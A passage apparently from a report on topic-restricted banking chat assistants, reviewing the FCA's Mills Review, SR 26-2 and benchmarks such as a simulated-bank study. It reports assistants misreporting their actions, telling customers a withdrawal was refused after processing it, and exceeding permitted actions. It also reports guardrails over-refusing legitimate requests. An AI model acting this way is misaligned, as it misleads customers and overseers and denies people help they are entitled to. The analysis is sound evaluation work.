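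The most harmful refusals concern debt. Suppose the customer who has no money until Friday asks, "Should I skip my loan payment?" Without answering yes or no, the assistant can explain the bank's arrangements for its own loan, bring in the team that deals with financial difficulty, and give the details of a free debt adviser. FCA rules expect lenders to tell borrowers in difficulty that free debt advice exists. If the assistant replies, "I can't give financial advice," the customer gets none of this help, and the bank may not record the hardship.

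### Where customers go instead

The best recent British evidence comes from Yonder Consulting's nationally representative survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Among those who had carried out at least one financial task, only 16% used AI for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions.

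Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Only about two in five people correctly identified the level of protection they would have if the advice was bad. City AM reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots, but gives neither the sample size nor the sponsor.

None of these figures shows that a bank's refusal causes customers to switch to a general-purpose tool. Interest in using AI was higher for debt advice, pensions and investments, which a ban on advice is likely to block, than for routine products. This overlap suggests a link, but there are other explanations. General-purpose tools are cheap or free, many people already use them for other things, and a customer may never have thought of asking the bank. People could also turn elsewhere before these tools existed. According to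 the FCA, many ask family and friends, and 45% of investors aged 18 to 34 had used social media to research investing.

Some customers have reason to be dissatisfied with the help financial firms offer. Mills cites a 2024 FCA survey in which 65% of adults agreed that there were suitable ways to contact a provider when they needed to, but only 45% of those with low financial capability did. This result does not show where people who did not agree went for help instead.

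A bank could test the effect of refusals by randomly assigning customers an assistant with either a broad or a narrow ban on financial advice, then asking both groups where else they had looked for help.

### The Mills Review and general-purpose assistants

If a bank's assistant writes "put your £20,000 in this fund", it has probably made a personal recommendation. If the assistant withholds that recommendation, the customer may get it from a general-purpose AI instead. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

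Mills did not settle the question, but recommended that the FCA consider reviewing it within three to six months, or by January 2027. The FCA uses "perimeter" to mean the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that do not. UK law draws this boundary by activity, so a technology company can fall inside it if it does what an adviser does. Mills wants lawyers to examine how the distinction between advice and guidance applies in a conversation, and whether general-purpose tools meet the "by way of business" test. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave both as they are.

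The review also warns that if AI companies begin to earn money from referrals or paid placement, their tools could do much the same work as regulated firms before regulators respond. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the risk of an uneven playing field, in which banks have obligations that AI platforms do not.

*FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have challenged the FCA over whether platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit. The FCA has responded cautiously. In October, Mercer reported that the regulator was folding six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work, and City AM reported that it wanted AI providers to add clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments,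 said it would not advocate new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Disclaimers may correct some people's beliefs about their protection, but they don't compensate people for bad advice.

### How wide the ban should be

Past mis-selling gives banks good reason to be strict about financial advice. British banks and other firms paid more than £38 billion in refunds and compensation over payment protection insurance, which many customers did not need or could not claim on. An assistant that recommends the bank's own products could repeat a sales mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. That risk is a strong reason not to let a model make unscripted recommendations, but it does not justify refusing to explain a fee.

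A broad ban also provides a margin for error. Models can slip from guidance into a recommendation, especially in long conversations, and they seldom have enough information about the customer to judge what is suitable. Suppose customers ask 10,000 "should I" questions a month, and the model would recommend a fund in 500 of its replies. If a check on replies missed 2% of those recommendations, 10 would reach customers. Banning all "should I" questions would prevent those 10, but the assistant would also have to decline 9,500 questions it could have answered lawfully.

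Which is worse depends on what those questions are about. Ten people might each lose thousands of pounds in an unsuitable fund, while most of the 9,500 would lose a few minutes. But if 200 of the 9,500 were asking what to do about debts they could not pay, the broad ban could easily do more harm. A bank can avoid much of this trade-off by treating debt and fees separately from investments and applying its strictest check only to replies that name an investment product.

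Unclear liability is a better reason for caution when a question is near the boundary between guidance and advice than when it is far from it. The FCA accepts that firms may need more clarity on where that boundary lies, and plans to consult on its guidance. Until then, a bank could reasonably stop its assistant from discussing individual funds with a customer who has just described their finances. Questions about savings rates or a debt charity's telephone number raise much less doubt, and refusing to answer them carries legal risks of its own.

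Supporters of a narrower ban can also argue that refused customers will turn to tools that offer less protection. But the argument lacks evidence that refusals cause this switch, and even a narrow ban blocks "Which fund should I buy?", the question that a general-purpose tool may be most likely to answer. To keep that customer, the bank has to offer an alternative, such as targeted support, an appointment with an adviser, or a link to MoneyHelper, the government-backed guidance service.

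## A simulated bank: forbidden actions and wrongful refusals measured

A bank that restricts its assistant needs to know how often the assistant does something forbidden and how often it refuses something the rules allow. Banks seldom publish either figure. Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, measured both in a simulated bank in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026). Huyut gave the same customer requests to four language models in five harnesses (the code around the model). For two of the models, changing the harness made more difference than changing the model.

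None of the harnesses included a topical guardrail, so the experiment shows only how an assistant handles messages that reach it, not what happens when a filter blocks them first.

### How the experiment worked

Northbridge Bank is a simulated bank whose assistant has six tools for looking up information and 13 for taking actions such as refunding a fee, blocking a card or passing a case to a supervisor. A 40-section manual sets the rules, though about half the sections are realistic filler on subjects such as opening hours. The rules fall into 11 families, most of which paraphrase EU law on consumer credit, payments, investments, data protection and money laundering.

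Huyut wrote 39 basic situations, worded each in two ways, and ran each version with and without pressure from an impatient customer. This gave 156 cases, which were run across four models and five harnesses for a total of 3,120 conversations. Each conversation had a prewritten second message from the customer. Where the right answer was no, the customer used this message to push back with a reason that changed nothing under the rules, such as being just over a time limit.

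A scoring program then read the assistant's messages and the log of its actions. It recorded a violation if the assistant had done or said anything forbidden, and an over-refusal if a required action was missing. For example, the manual lets the assistant refund a personal customer up to €50 in fees per conversation. Refunding €60 is a violation, and refusing a permitted €40 refund is an over-refusal. A case counts as correct only if it contains neither error. The simulated bank never blocked an action, so any forbidden refund the assistant ordered went through.

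| Harness | How it works | Correct | Violations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pipeline | Software does the lookups, then the model returns a list of actions and a message | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Tool loop | The model calls one tool at a time and has the whole manual in its instructions | 88.8% | 9.6% |
| Policy by search | A tool loop in which the model must search for the relevant part of the manual | 87.3% | 11.5% |
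| Long memory | A tool loop with 80 harmless entries from the customer's history added | 88.5% | 11.1% |
| Reviewer | A tool loop in which the same model checks each change and message first | 92.1% | 6.4% |

The pipeline's 7.4% is calculated from Huyut's total of 287 conversations with a violation. In another 42 conversations, the only error was an over-refusal. Given the manual and a tool for every permitted action, these models were much more likely to commit a violation than to over-refuse.

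### What the harness changed

Accuracy varied more within some models than the averages show. The model qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% of cases right with a reviewer, the best result of the four, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, the worst, a spread of 11.5 percentage points. For deepseek-v4.1-flash the spread was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. Huyut's test of whether the harness affects some models more than others fell just short of the usual standard of evidence (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive. It is still a good reason for a bank to distrust a score that a vendor obtained with a different harness.

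Adding a reviewer was the most effective single change. Before any action or message took effect, a second copy of the same model read it alongside the manual and the conversation, and could block it with a reason. Compared with the plain tool loop, violations fell from 60 to 40 out of 624 conversations. Over-refusals fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, although Huyut had predicted a rise. The models had to process about 1.8 times as much input text. deepseek-v4-flash improved from 84.6% to 92.9%, but gemma-4-31b did not improve. Not every reviewer would make so few wrongful rejections. Huyut cites a study in which a model reviewing its own kind rejected 35% of correct answers in mathematics.

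Pressure from the customer mattered less than one might expect. Violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, which may be chance.

Two of the rule families directly concern duty-triggering messages. The manual requires the assistant to log every complaint and give the customer a reference, and the models did this correctly in 100% of cases in every harness. The test has only 39 situations across 11 families, so it can include only a few kinds of complaint, but the result suggests that a model will usually log a complaint if it receives it and has both a rule about complaints and a tool for logging them. A bank that finds complaints missing should first check whatever handles messages before they reach the model.

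The other family covers customers in financial difficulty, whom the assistant must refer to the hardship team without offering new credit. Four of the harnesses scored 100%, but the score fell to 84% when the model had to search for the policy. The search returned the two sections of the manual that shared the most words with the model's query, and in 111 of the 624 search conversations it found no relevant section. Violations were more common in those conversations, at 17.1% against 10.3%. This could have lowered the hardship score, because a message such as "I've got no money until Friday" may share no words with a section on arrears and forbearance. Unless the model searches in the bank's own vocabulary, it will not find the rule. A bank could avoid this by keeping the few rules on complaints, disputes, fraud and hardship permanently in the model's instructions and leaving only the rest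 to search.

### Two loans signed a day apart

Most of the errors came from rules that require counting days. EU consumer credit law lets a borrower withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Northbridge's manual starts the count on the day after signing and excludes mortgages. The date in the simulation is always October 26, 2026, and customers give the date they signed, so the assistant has to work out how many days have passed.

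Suppose today is October 26, and customers can withdraw from a loan agreement up to the 14th day after signing it. A customer who signed on October 12 can still withdraw today, so the assistant should process the withdrawal. A customer who signed on October 11 had until October 25, so the assistant should decline it.

The models handled the withdrawal family correctly only 67% to 71% of the time, whichever harness they ran in. The most frequent error in the whole experiment was processing a withdrawal that the manual did not permit, which happened in 154 conversations. Huyut does not report how these errors divide between late requests and mortgages. The share of correct cases was 66.7% both with and without the reviewer, plausibly because the second copy of the model miscounts in the same way as the original. The reviewer did raise the share from 69% to 88% for another time limit, the 13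 months that customers have to report an unauthorised payment.

Ordinary code suits such a rule better. It adds 14 days to the signing date in the bank's records, which gives October 26 for one customer and October 25 for the other, and refuses the withdrawal if that date has passed. It gives the same answer no matter how the customer words the request or how hard they push, and a programmer can test it on every date near the limit. If the bank builds the check into the withdrawal tool, a model that miscounts can't process a late withdrawal. The model still has to recognise that "I've changed my mind about the loan" is a request to withdraw, and it can tell the late customer about early repayment, which EU law allows at any time.

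A bank that copied the manual's deadline rule into its code could refuse a customer who was in time. October 25, 2026 is a Sunday, and under the EU's general rules on time limits, a period that would end on a Sunday normally runs until the end of the next working day. A real lender might therefore have to accept the late customer's request on Monday, October 26. Huyut makes clear that the manual's way of counting is its own, so the simulation scored the models against the right standard for Northbridge.

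*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested fixed checks on a larger scale, in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model turns a written policy into code, which then allows or blocks each action the assistant attempts. Among actions that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

They also found errors in the fixed checks. The language model turned the instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. During development, they ran the rules over recorded conversations before using them and found another rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in conversations that had ended successfully.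 A faulty line of code gets the same kind of customer wrong every time, whereas a model that miscounts a date gets only some wrong, but the faulty code is easier to find and repair.

### Actions that the assistant denied

Huyut also found that in 75 of the 287 conversations with a violation (26%), the assistant told the customer it had not done something it had just done.

The assistant miscounts the days for the customer who signed on October 11 and processes the withdrawal. The customer's prewritten second message then asks for an exception because the request is only just late. The assistant replies that the withdrawal period has expired and that it cannot process the request. The customer leaves believing that the loan continues, but the bank has recorded it as ended, and under EU law a borrower who withdraws must repay the money within 30 days.

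Someone reading only the transcript would see a late request and a polite, correct refusal, and would have no reason to open the action log. Sampling more conversations would not help. Weekly transcript reading, as at the firm in the FCA's review, can catch a complaint that a guardrail has turned away, because the refusal is in the text, but staff can catch a denied action only by comparing the text with the log.

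The problem was worst in the pipeline, where it affected 41% of violations. There the model writes its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several conversations it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after the withdrawal was already on the list. A bank could reduce this error by having the model do its calculations before it lists any actions.

The 26% is approximate. Two language models compared the messages with the actions, and the figure counts only the cases on which both agreed. The more liberal model's labels alone would have given 41%. Huyut checked 100 conversations without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The prewritten follow-up may also have inflated the figure, since a customer who asks for an exception implies that the bank has already said no, and the assistant may have gone along with that.

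The same mismatch occurs outside banking. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) includes an example from a simulated legal setting in which a model's reply counted as a refusal, even though the model had called a tool to search a case file, including privileged material.

### Limits of the simulation

The customers and the bank are synthetic, and one manual cannot represent the rules of every bank. Huyut's simulated customers sent their second message regardless of what the assistant had said, whereas real customers react to its replies. This keeps the cases comparable but makes some conversations unnatural.

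All four models are mid-sized, with weights that anyone can download, and Huyut switched off their reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models can do before answering. Huyut chose this setup because a European or Turkish bank that must keep customer data on its own premises could run it. The results therefore describe an economical assistant, not the best that a bank could buy in late 2026. A stronger model, or one of these with reasoning on, may well count 14 days correctly, and the effect of the harness could also change.

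Some of the manual's rules are also stricter than the law. EU law requires a warning when a complex investment appears inappropriate for a customer, but Northbridge's assistant must refuse the order. It must also refuse a loan application until the customer has stated the correct annual percentage rate. A violation in this experiment therefore breaches the manual but not always the law. The more troubling problem for customers is that an assistant that follows an overcautious manual perfectly will refuse things the law allows, and the scoring program will mark all those refusals correct.

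### Why other tests report much lower scores

In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested similar assistants and got results that look incompatible with Huyut's. They ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks, including 20 in banking, across six regulated fields. For each run, they checked whether the model reached the right result and whether it followed every required step. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right result, but only 5.7% also followed every required step.

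One of the paper's examples is the notice that Regulation E requires when a bank wants written confirmation of an error reported by voice. An assistant can file the dispute correctly but omit this notice, and the bank's records look the same whether or not it was given.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder search problem. Its simulated bank has 698 documents, and an average task draws on about 19 of them and takes nearly ten tool calls. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an assistant that misses the right page can't use them. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. When the researchers gave the models the right documents, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so search was not the main obstacle. Models often guessed what a vague request meant instead of asking. Some credited customers for disputes still under review because the customer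 said the bank had approved them.

Scores on this test have since doubled. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tracks current models, with 51.3%.

| Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Huyut, by harness | No forbidden action and no required action missing | 87.3% to 92.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking tasks | The right result | 94.3% |
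| Yu and colleagues, banking tasks | The right result and every required step | 5.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, best model in March 2026 | The right final records after searching 698 documents | 25.5% |

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap. Huyut and the CXBench team both tested deepseek-v4-flash. It got between 85% and 93% of Huyut's cases right but passed both CXBench checks in only 13% of runs across all six fields.

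Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Huyut's program checked for a limited set of forbidden and required actions. In CXBench, a language model also checked each conversation against a list of things the assistant should have said or done, and a run failed if it missed a single item. Of the 466 runs with the right result but the wrong process, 329 failed only because of the language model's review. Without that review, 53% of all runs would have passed on both result and process, instead of 14%.

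A software engineer who reviewed 120 runs by one model agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts. But no lawyer validated the checklist, and some of its items come from companies' procedures or from the test's own controls. The 5.7% therefore measures how often assistants completed a demanding checklist, not how often they complied with the law.

Task length probably explains part of the difference too, especially in *τ-Knowledge*. An assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes a ten-step task in 35% of attempts. Scoring the same conversations both ways would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this yet. Huyut has published the logs of all 3,120 conversations, so others could check them for missing disclosures.

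Other work also suggests that omissions deserve more attention. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested assistants that work with companies' customer records. In tasks with explicit prohibitions, the assistants avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials, but they both avoided everything forbidden and did everything required in only 66.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the failures were therefore omissions, the reverse of what Huyut found. *Bank-World* (2026) includes tasks in which the total balance is correct even though money went to someone not entitled to it or nobody gave the necessary approval.

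### When an added guardrail refuses too much

Huyut's reviewer reduced violations without adding refusals. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, got a less favorable result from a filter on an assistant that briefs investors on Korean companies. The assistant must not recommend shares or reveal its internal records. They ran 120 conversations under each of three arrangements, and in 30 of them the user tried to provoke a violation.

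With instructions alone, the assistant broke the rules in response to all 30 provocations. With the filter, it never broke them, but the filter refused 28 of the provocations and four of the 90 ordinary questions, so only 88 of the 120 answers were useful. In the remaining arrangement, software checked the model's draft and, if the draft broke a rule, replaced it with an answer assembled from approved facts. This version had no violations and no refusals.

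Most of the lost answers were therefore replies to people asking for something forbidden. Losing them still matters, because a bank customer who asks "Which fund should I buy?" needs more than a refusal.

The filter and Huyut's reviewer may have performed so differently because of what happened after a block. The reviewer blocked something in 14.1% of conversations, but it returned its reasons to the assistant, which could then try a permitted action or reword its message. The filter provided no alternative to a blocked answer. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the two studies also differ in their tasks, their models and the kind of check. An easy test would be to run Huyut's reviewer once with its reasons and once with a bare refusal.

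### What US model-risk guidance leaves out

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 document that had been their main guidance on how banks should test the models they use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, recommends that banks validate a model before using it, compare its output with real results and keep monitoring it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

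The exclusion covers any assistant built on a language model. The guidance also excludes fixed, rule-based software, so it would not apply to the code that counts the 14 days. It does apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which may include a small off-topic classifier that only produces a score. A bank could therefore validate its classifier as the agencies recommend without testing the assistant behind it or measuring how many complaints the combined system loses.

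Generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, so banks cannot ignore the risks of their assistants. Even where SR 26-2 applies, it is not itself enforceable, but the agencies can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

American banks lack a common standard for whether to test an assistant's model alone or with its harness, what to count as a failure, and which changes call for a new test. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Huyut argues that banks should validate each combination of model and harness. On that view, a bank that moved its manual from the model's instructions to a search tool would have to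 repeat its tests, even though the model had not changed.

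## What a topic restriction must guarantee, and how to test it

US guidance on model risk leaves banks to decide what counts as a failure of an assistant. For topic restriction, a bank can work this out from its duties to customers. The table lists six requirements, the main duty behind each, and the parts of the system that can meet each requirement.

| Requirement | Main duty behind it | What can meet it |
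|---|---|---|
| The bank never closes a duty-triggering message as off-topic | Handling disputes and complaints by a deadline | A separate check before the guardrail, and a complaints system that accepts cases from chat |
| Every refusal offers a route to help that works | Avoiding unreasonable barriers to support | Approved wording in the guardrail, and staff who answer |
| The assistant splits a mixed message and handles each part | Every duty that the message triggers | A component that can give one message several labels |
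| Customers can ask for staff in ordinary words | The right to reach a person, where the law grants one | A check before the guardrail, and enough staff |
| The bank records the time and content of each notice | Meeting deadlines that run from receipt | Fixed code |
| The restriction works as well in other languages and for disabled or distressed customers | Care for vulnerable customers | Tests for each group, accessible channels and trained staff |

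The topical guardrail cannot meet any of these requirements alone. A requirement that something "never" happen cannot depend on a classifier, because even a good one makes mistakes. A bank can reduce the harm from these mistakes with fixed code that lets an off-topic verdict withhold an answer but not end the conversation, hide the button for reaching staff or delete the message.

A guardrail can add a telephone number to every refusal, but it can't ensure that someone answers. The contact route also has to suit the customer, and a telephone number is little use to someone who is deaf. Finding the right contact information is already a common problem. The FCA's *Consumer support outcome* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which consumers found this difficult or impossible in 19% of their recent attempts to contact a financial firm.

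Sometimes a filter outside the bank's own guardrail blocks the reply. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, got blank replies from Fable 5 in up to 7.5% of attempts because a filter had removed the text. For 46 of the tasks, none of three separate runs produced a usable reply, so retrying those would not have helped. The test software recorded each blank as a successful call, and a bank's software could easily do the same. A few lines of code can detect an empty reply and show approved text that tells the customer how to reach staff.

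The code that records a notice should run before any model processes the message, so that the notice is recorded even if the model fails. Later entries should come from the system that opened the case, because an assistant's message can contradict its actions.

Accurate information is not on the list, because it depends on retrieving approved text and checking replies against it, not on restricting topics.

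### The double-charge message in two designs

Suppose a debit card customer of an American bank sends the double-charge message, including the statement of hardship and the question about the chief executive's bonus, on Monday, June 1, 2026. A topic-first design runs the topical filter before anything else, while a duty-first design checks for content that triggers a duty before filtering by topic. The table assumes that the topical filter labels the whole message off-topic.

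| | Topic-first design | Duty-first design |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The filter labels the message off-topic | Fixed code saves the full text and the time of receipt |
| Step 2 | The chat sends a standard refusal and closes | A duty check returns three labels: dispute, hardship and complaint |
| Step 3 | None | Fixed code opens a dispute and a complaint, and alerts the team that handles financial difficulty |
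| Step 4 | None | The topical guardrail judges the rest of the message and declines the bonus question |
| Reply | "I can only help with banking questions." | "I've opened a dispute about the second charge and logged a complaint. Your reference is 4471. Someone from our support team will join this chat to talk about how you can manage until Friday. I can't discuss executives' pay." |
| Record | A transcript labelled off-topic, and no case | Two linked cases with the customer's own words, the time of receipt and the date by which the bank must act |

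If the assistant checks the topic first, the bank does not know that it has a Regulation E deadline, and the customer's rights depend on that one check.

In the duty-first design, the model that runs the duty check has no tools and only returns labels, so a hostile message can't make it do anything else. The reply consists of approved sentences, and code inserts the reference number only after the case system has issued one. This prevents a chat service from promising a dispute that nobody has opened, as happened to the customer who complained to the CFPB in January 2023.

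Some British firms already use parts of this design. In its review of customer support, the FCA praised firms whose chatbots automatically pass questions about bereavement to staff. It also praised a firm whose web chat flags keywords linked to vulnerability and moves the customers who use them into a priority queue. Keywords are a reasonable start, but they miss customers who describe their situation in slang.

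### How well software detects complaints

The duty-first design depends on its duty check recognising complaints, which is hard to do. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) was the first systematic attempt to detect them. Its best model, trained on English tweets covering nine domains, reached an F1 score of 79 out of 100, a measure that combines precision and recall. If the two were equal, the model missed about one complaint in five.

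Current language models should do better, but the definition of a complaint also matters. The 2019 study treated a complaint as an expression of a mismatch between expectations and reality. Under the FCA's definition, the customer must also allege loss, distress or inconvenience, so a bank has to label its own examples.

A more recent study, *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), covers 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose software labelled the conversations using GPT-5.4. The model estimated how satisfied each customer was, and separately judged whether the customer had reported a concrete problem. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, and the model identified only 31% of the 355 that received a low score (1 to 3 out of 5).

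One customer whose satisfaction the model overestimated had a problem much like the double charge. The platform had taken a donation twice, and the customer had asked for a refund, sent proof and stayed polite. The model's estimate was 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

A check for any reported problem could have caught this customer, but it would also catch most of the others, since GPT-5.4 found a concrete problem in 76% of all the conversations. Sending that many chats to staff would remove most of the reason for having an assistant. The duty check should therefore look for specific content, such as a payment the customer disputes or a bill the customer cannot pay, which is easier to identify than whether the customer is unhappy.

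### What the duty-first design costs

The earlier classifier example can show how large the drawbacks are. A bank receives 1,000,000 messages a year, including 10,000 complaints and disputes, and its topical filter blocks 300 of these complaints and disputes. Suppose the bank adds a duty check that recognises 99% of the complaints and disputes and wrongly flags 2% of all other messages.

The duty check misses 100 complaints and disputes. If the filter blocks 3% of these, as before, the bank loses three instead of 300. The true figure would probably be higher, though no more than 100, because wording that causes the duty check to miss a complaint may also cause the filter to block it.

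The check also sends staff 19,800 false alarms, twice the number of genuine cases it finds. At five minutes each, these take 1,650 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. The bank therefore uses six to eight hours of staff time for each complaint or dispute it would otherwise have lost. It can reduce this time by asking customers to confirm that they want an investigation, provided it has already opened the case and does not treat silence as a withdrawal. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake Apple made with its second form.

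Handovers also lengthen queues, and the effect grows quickly as staff get busier. Suppose one member of staff can handle 12 chats an hour and receives nine. In the simplest queueing model, where chats arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is 15 minutes. If 11 chats arrive each hour, it is 55 minutes. A fraud victim in that queue waits behind customers who were handed over unnecessarily, so the bank needs to put fraud reports and hardship cases ahead of the rest.

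Some misuse will get through too. Someone who writes "I want to complain that you won't write my essay" will probably get a case number and a few minutes of staff time. The topical guardrail still declines the essay, because the duty check opens cases but does not widen the assistant's scope. Fraudsters may also learn that reporting a dispute gets them to staff sooner, so staff still have to verify the person's identity before moving any money.

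### How large a test must be

A bank that wants to show that its system rarely loses duty-triggering messages needs more test cases than most published tests include. Suppose the system misses a share *p* of these messages. The chance that it handles *n* independent cases without a single miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the bank runs *n* cases, sees no misses and wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives:

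n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Messages lost per 10,000 at that rate | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

These numbers apply to one kind of message. A bank that wants to rule out a 0.5% miss rate separately for complaints, payment disputes, fraud reports, hardship and requests for staff needs 2,990 cases in total. If it also wants a separate result for customers with limited English, it needs more.

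A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in 598 cases is 45%. The bank would do better to plan a larger test that allows for a few misses. With one miss allowed, ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 950 cases. The bank should not respond to a miss by fixing it and running the same cases again, because the system would then have been adjusted to the test.

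*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports results on this scale for a customer support agent in live use. Experts assessed 722 segments of its conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% of them (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The sample was easily large enough to show that the error rate was below the acceptance limit of 5%, but it would have been too small to show that the rate was below 1%.

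The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but a reworded case is not independent of the original. Huyut's 156 cases, for example, came from 39 basic situations. If a guardrail treats every version of a situation alike, 600 versions of 30 situations provide little more evidence than 30 cases.

### Why developers' own cases can mislead

The calculation applies only to messages like those in the test. Developers know what the assistant is for, so they tend to write complaints that are clear, complete and about one thing. Their test cases may resemble the examples they used to build the guardrail, and a perfect score would show little about how the guardrail handles a customer who writes three angry words.

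Huyut's experiment shows how much the choice of test cases can affect the results. In a first pilot, the models handled 97.3% to 100% of cases correctly in every harness. Huyut then made the tasks more realistic, with a longer manual, calendar dates instead of day counts, requests that combined several matters, and a second message from the customer. The range fell to 87.3% to 92.1%.

Simulated customers can add variety to the tests, but their design also introduces assumptions. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) has a language model play a dissatisfied customer with a set profile, communication style and expectation. The conversation begins after the customer has filed a formal complaint, so the simulation omits the stage at which a guardrail could prevent the complaint from being filed.

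A bank can at least check that its test cases are not all easy. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a model rates how a complaint to a bank is written, including how severe the described harm is and how clearly it alleges a specific error, without judging whether the complaint is justified. A bank could label its test cases the same way and report the miss rate for vague complaints separately.

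The best correction is to review a random sample of the messages the guardrail has blocked, because real customers wrote them. In the classifier example, the filter blocks 48,400 messages a year, of which 300 are complaints or disputes. If staff read 1,000 of the blocked messages, they should find about six. Finding six would suggest that the filter blocks about 290 complaints and disputes a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 630. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to correct a bank that believed it was blocking none.

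The sample has to be random, because staff who read only the messages with low confidence scores will miss the complaints that the classifier rejected with high confidence. Reviewers should not see the classifier's score, and some of them need to know the languages that customers use.

This review can't find complaints that passed the guardrail but that the assistant then ignored. To find those, the bank needs to draw a second random sample from the conversations that got through and compare each one with the log of what the assistant did. This sample must be larger than the first because only about 1% of the messages that get through in this example are complaints or disputes.

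### Measures that hide harm and measures that reveal it

Companies often judge an assistant by containment, the share of conversations that never reach a member of staff. High containment is good if the assistant solved the customers' problems, but customers who give up also count as contained. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* warns that rewarding containment can produce more conversations that don't help the customer. It adds that some pricing models treat a handover as a costly failure, which gives the supplier a reason to avoid one.

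Containment can even rise because the assistant treats people badly. A survey by the research company Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. If customers stop using the assistant after it refuses them, the remaining users are the ones it serves well. Gartner recommends limiting the chatbot to a narrow range of issues that it resolves reliably, with a visible path to a person who receives the information already collected. On that advice, an assistant with a narrow scope can provide good service only if the handover works.

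Transcript reviews do not always distinguish solved problems from abandoned ones. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives criteria for automated call reviews, in which one sign that the agent resolved the issue is that the customer acknowledges the resolution with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". But Potteiger describes a customer who wrote "ok, thanks" about a refund that would not go through, then rated the conversation 1. The criteria also include whether the agent avoided helping the customer in any way, which is a more useful question for topic restriction.

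Customer ratings cover too few conversations to fill this gap. Customers rated only 5.55% of the conversations in Potteiger's study, and those who give up may be less likely to leave a rating.

Britain's FCA has found similar weaknesses in firms' own monitoring. It criticised firms that relied on contact rates and waiting times, and 13% of the firms it surveyed did no quality assurance on their support channels. Its *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) found firms measuring activity instead of customer outcomes. The FCA considered the evidence stronger where firms tested whether a change had reduced repeat contact, avoidable effort and unresolved problems.

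One of the FCA's examples of good practice, the in-app chat with AI keyword recognition, still relies on speed as evidence of success. The firm's average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time from four days to under three hours. But a guardrail that blocked complaints would also shorten the response time, because a refusal takes seconds, and the resolution time may leave out problems for which nobody opened a case.

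| Common measure | What it can hide | A measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Customers who gave up | Share of customers who contact the bank again within a week, through any channel |
| First response time | Instant refusals | Time from the customer's message to an open case |
| Number of complaints | Complaints that the guardrail blocked | Complaints found in a random sample of blocked messages |
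| Average rating for vulnerable customers | Poor results for one group among them | Separate results for health, money problems and life events such as bereavement |
| Handovers started | Customers who never reached anyone | Share of requests for staff that led to a conversation with a person |

Complaints to outside bodies are also a weak signal. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This could mean that the assistants work well, or that customers don't know a classifier was involved. If a guardrail stopped a customer from disputing a double charge, for example, the customer would probably complain about the charge. The ombudsman also asked the FCA to clarify what it expects of firms on keeping records and giving customers a way to reach a person.

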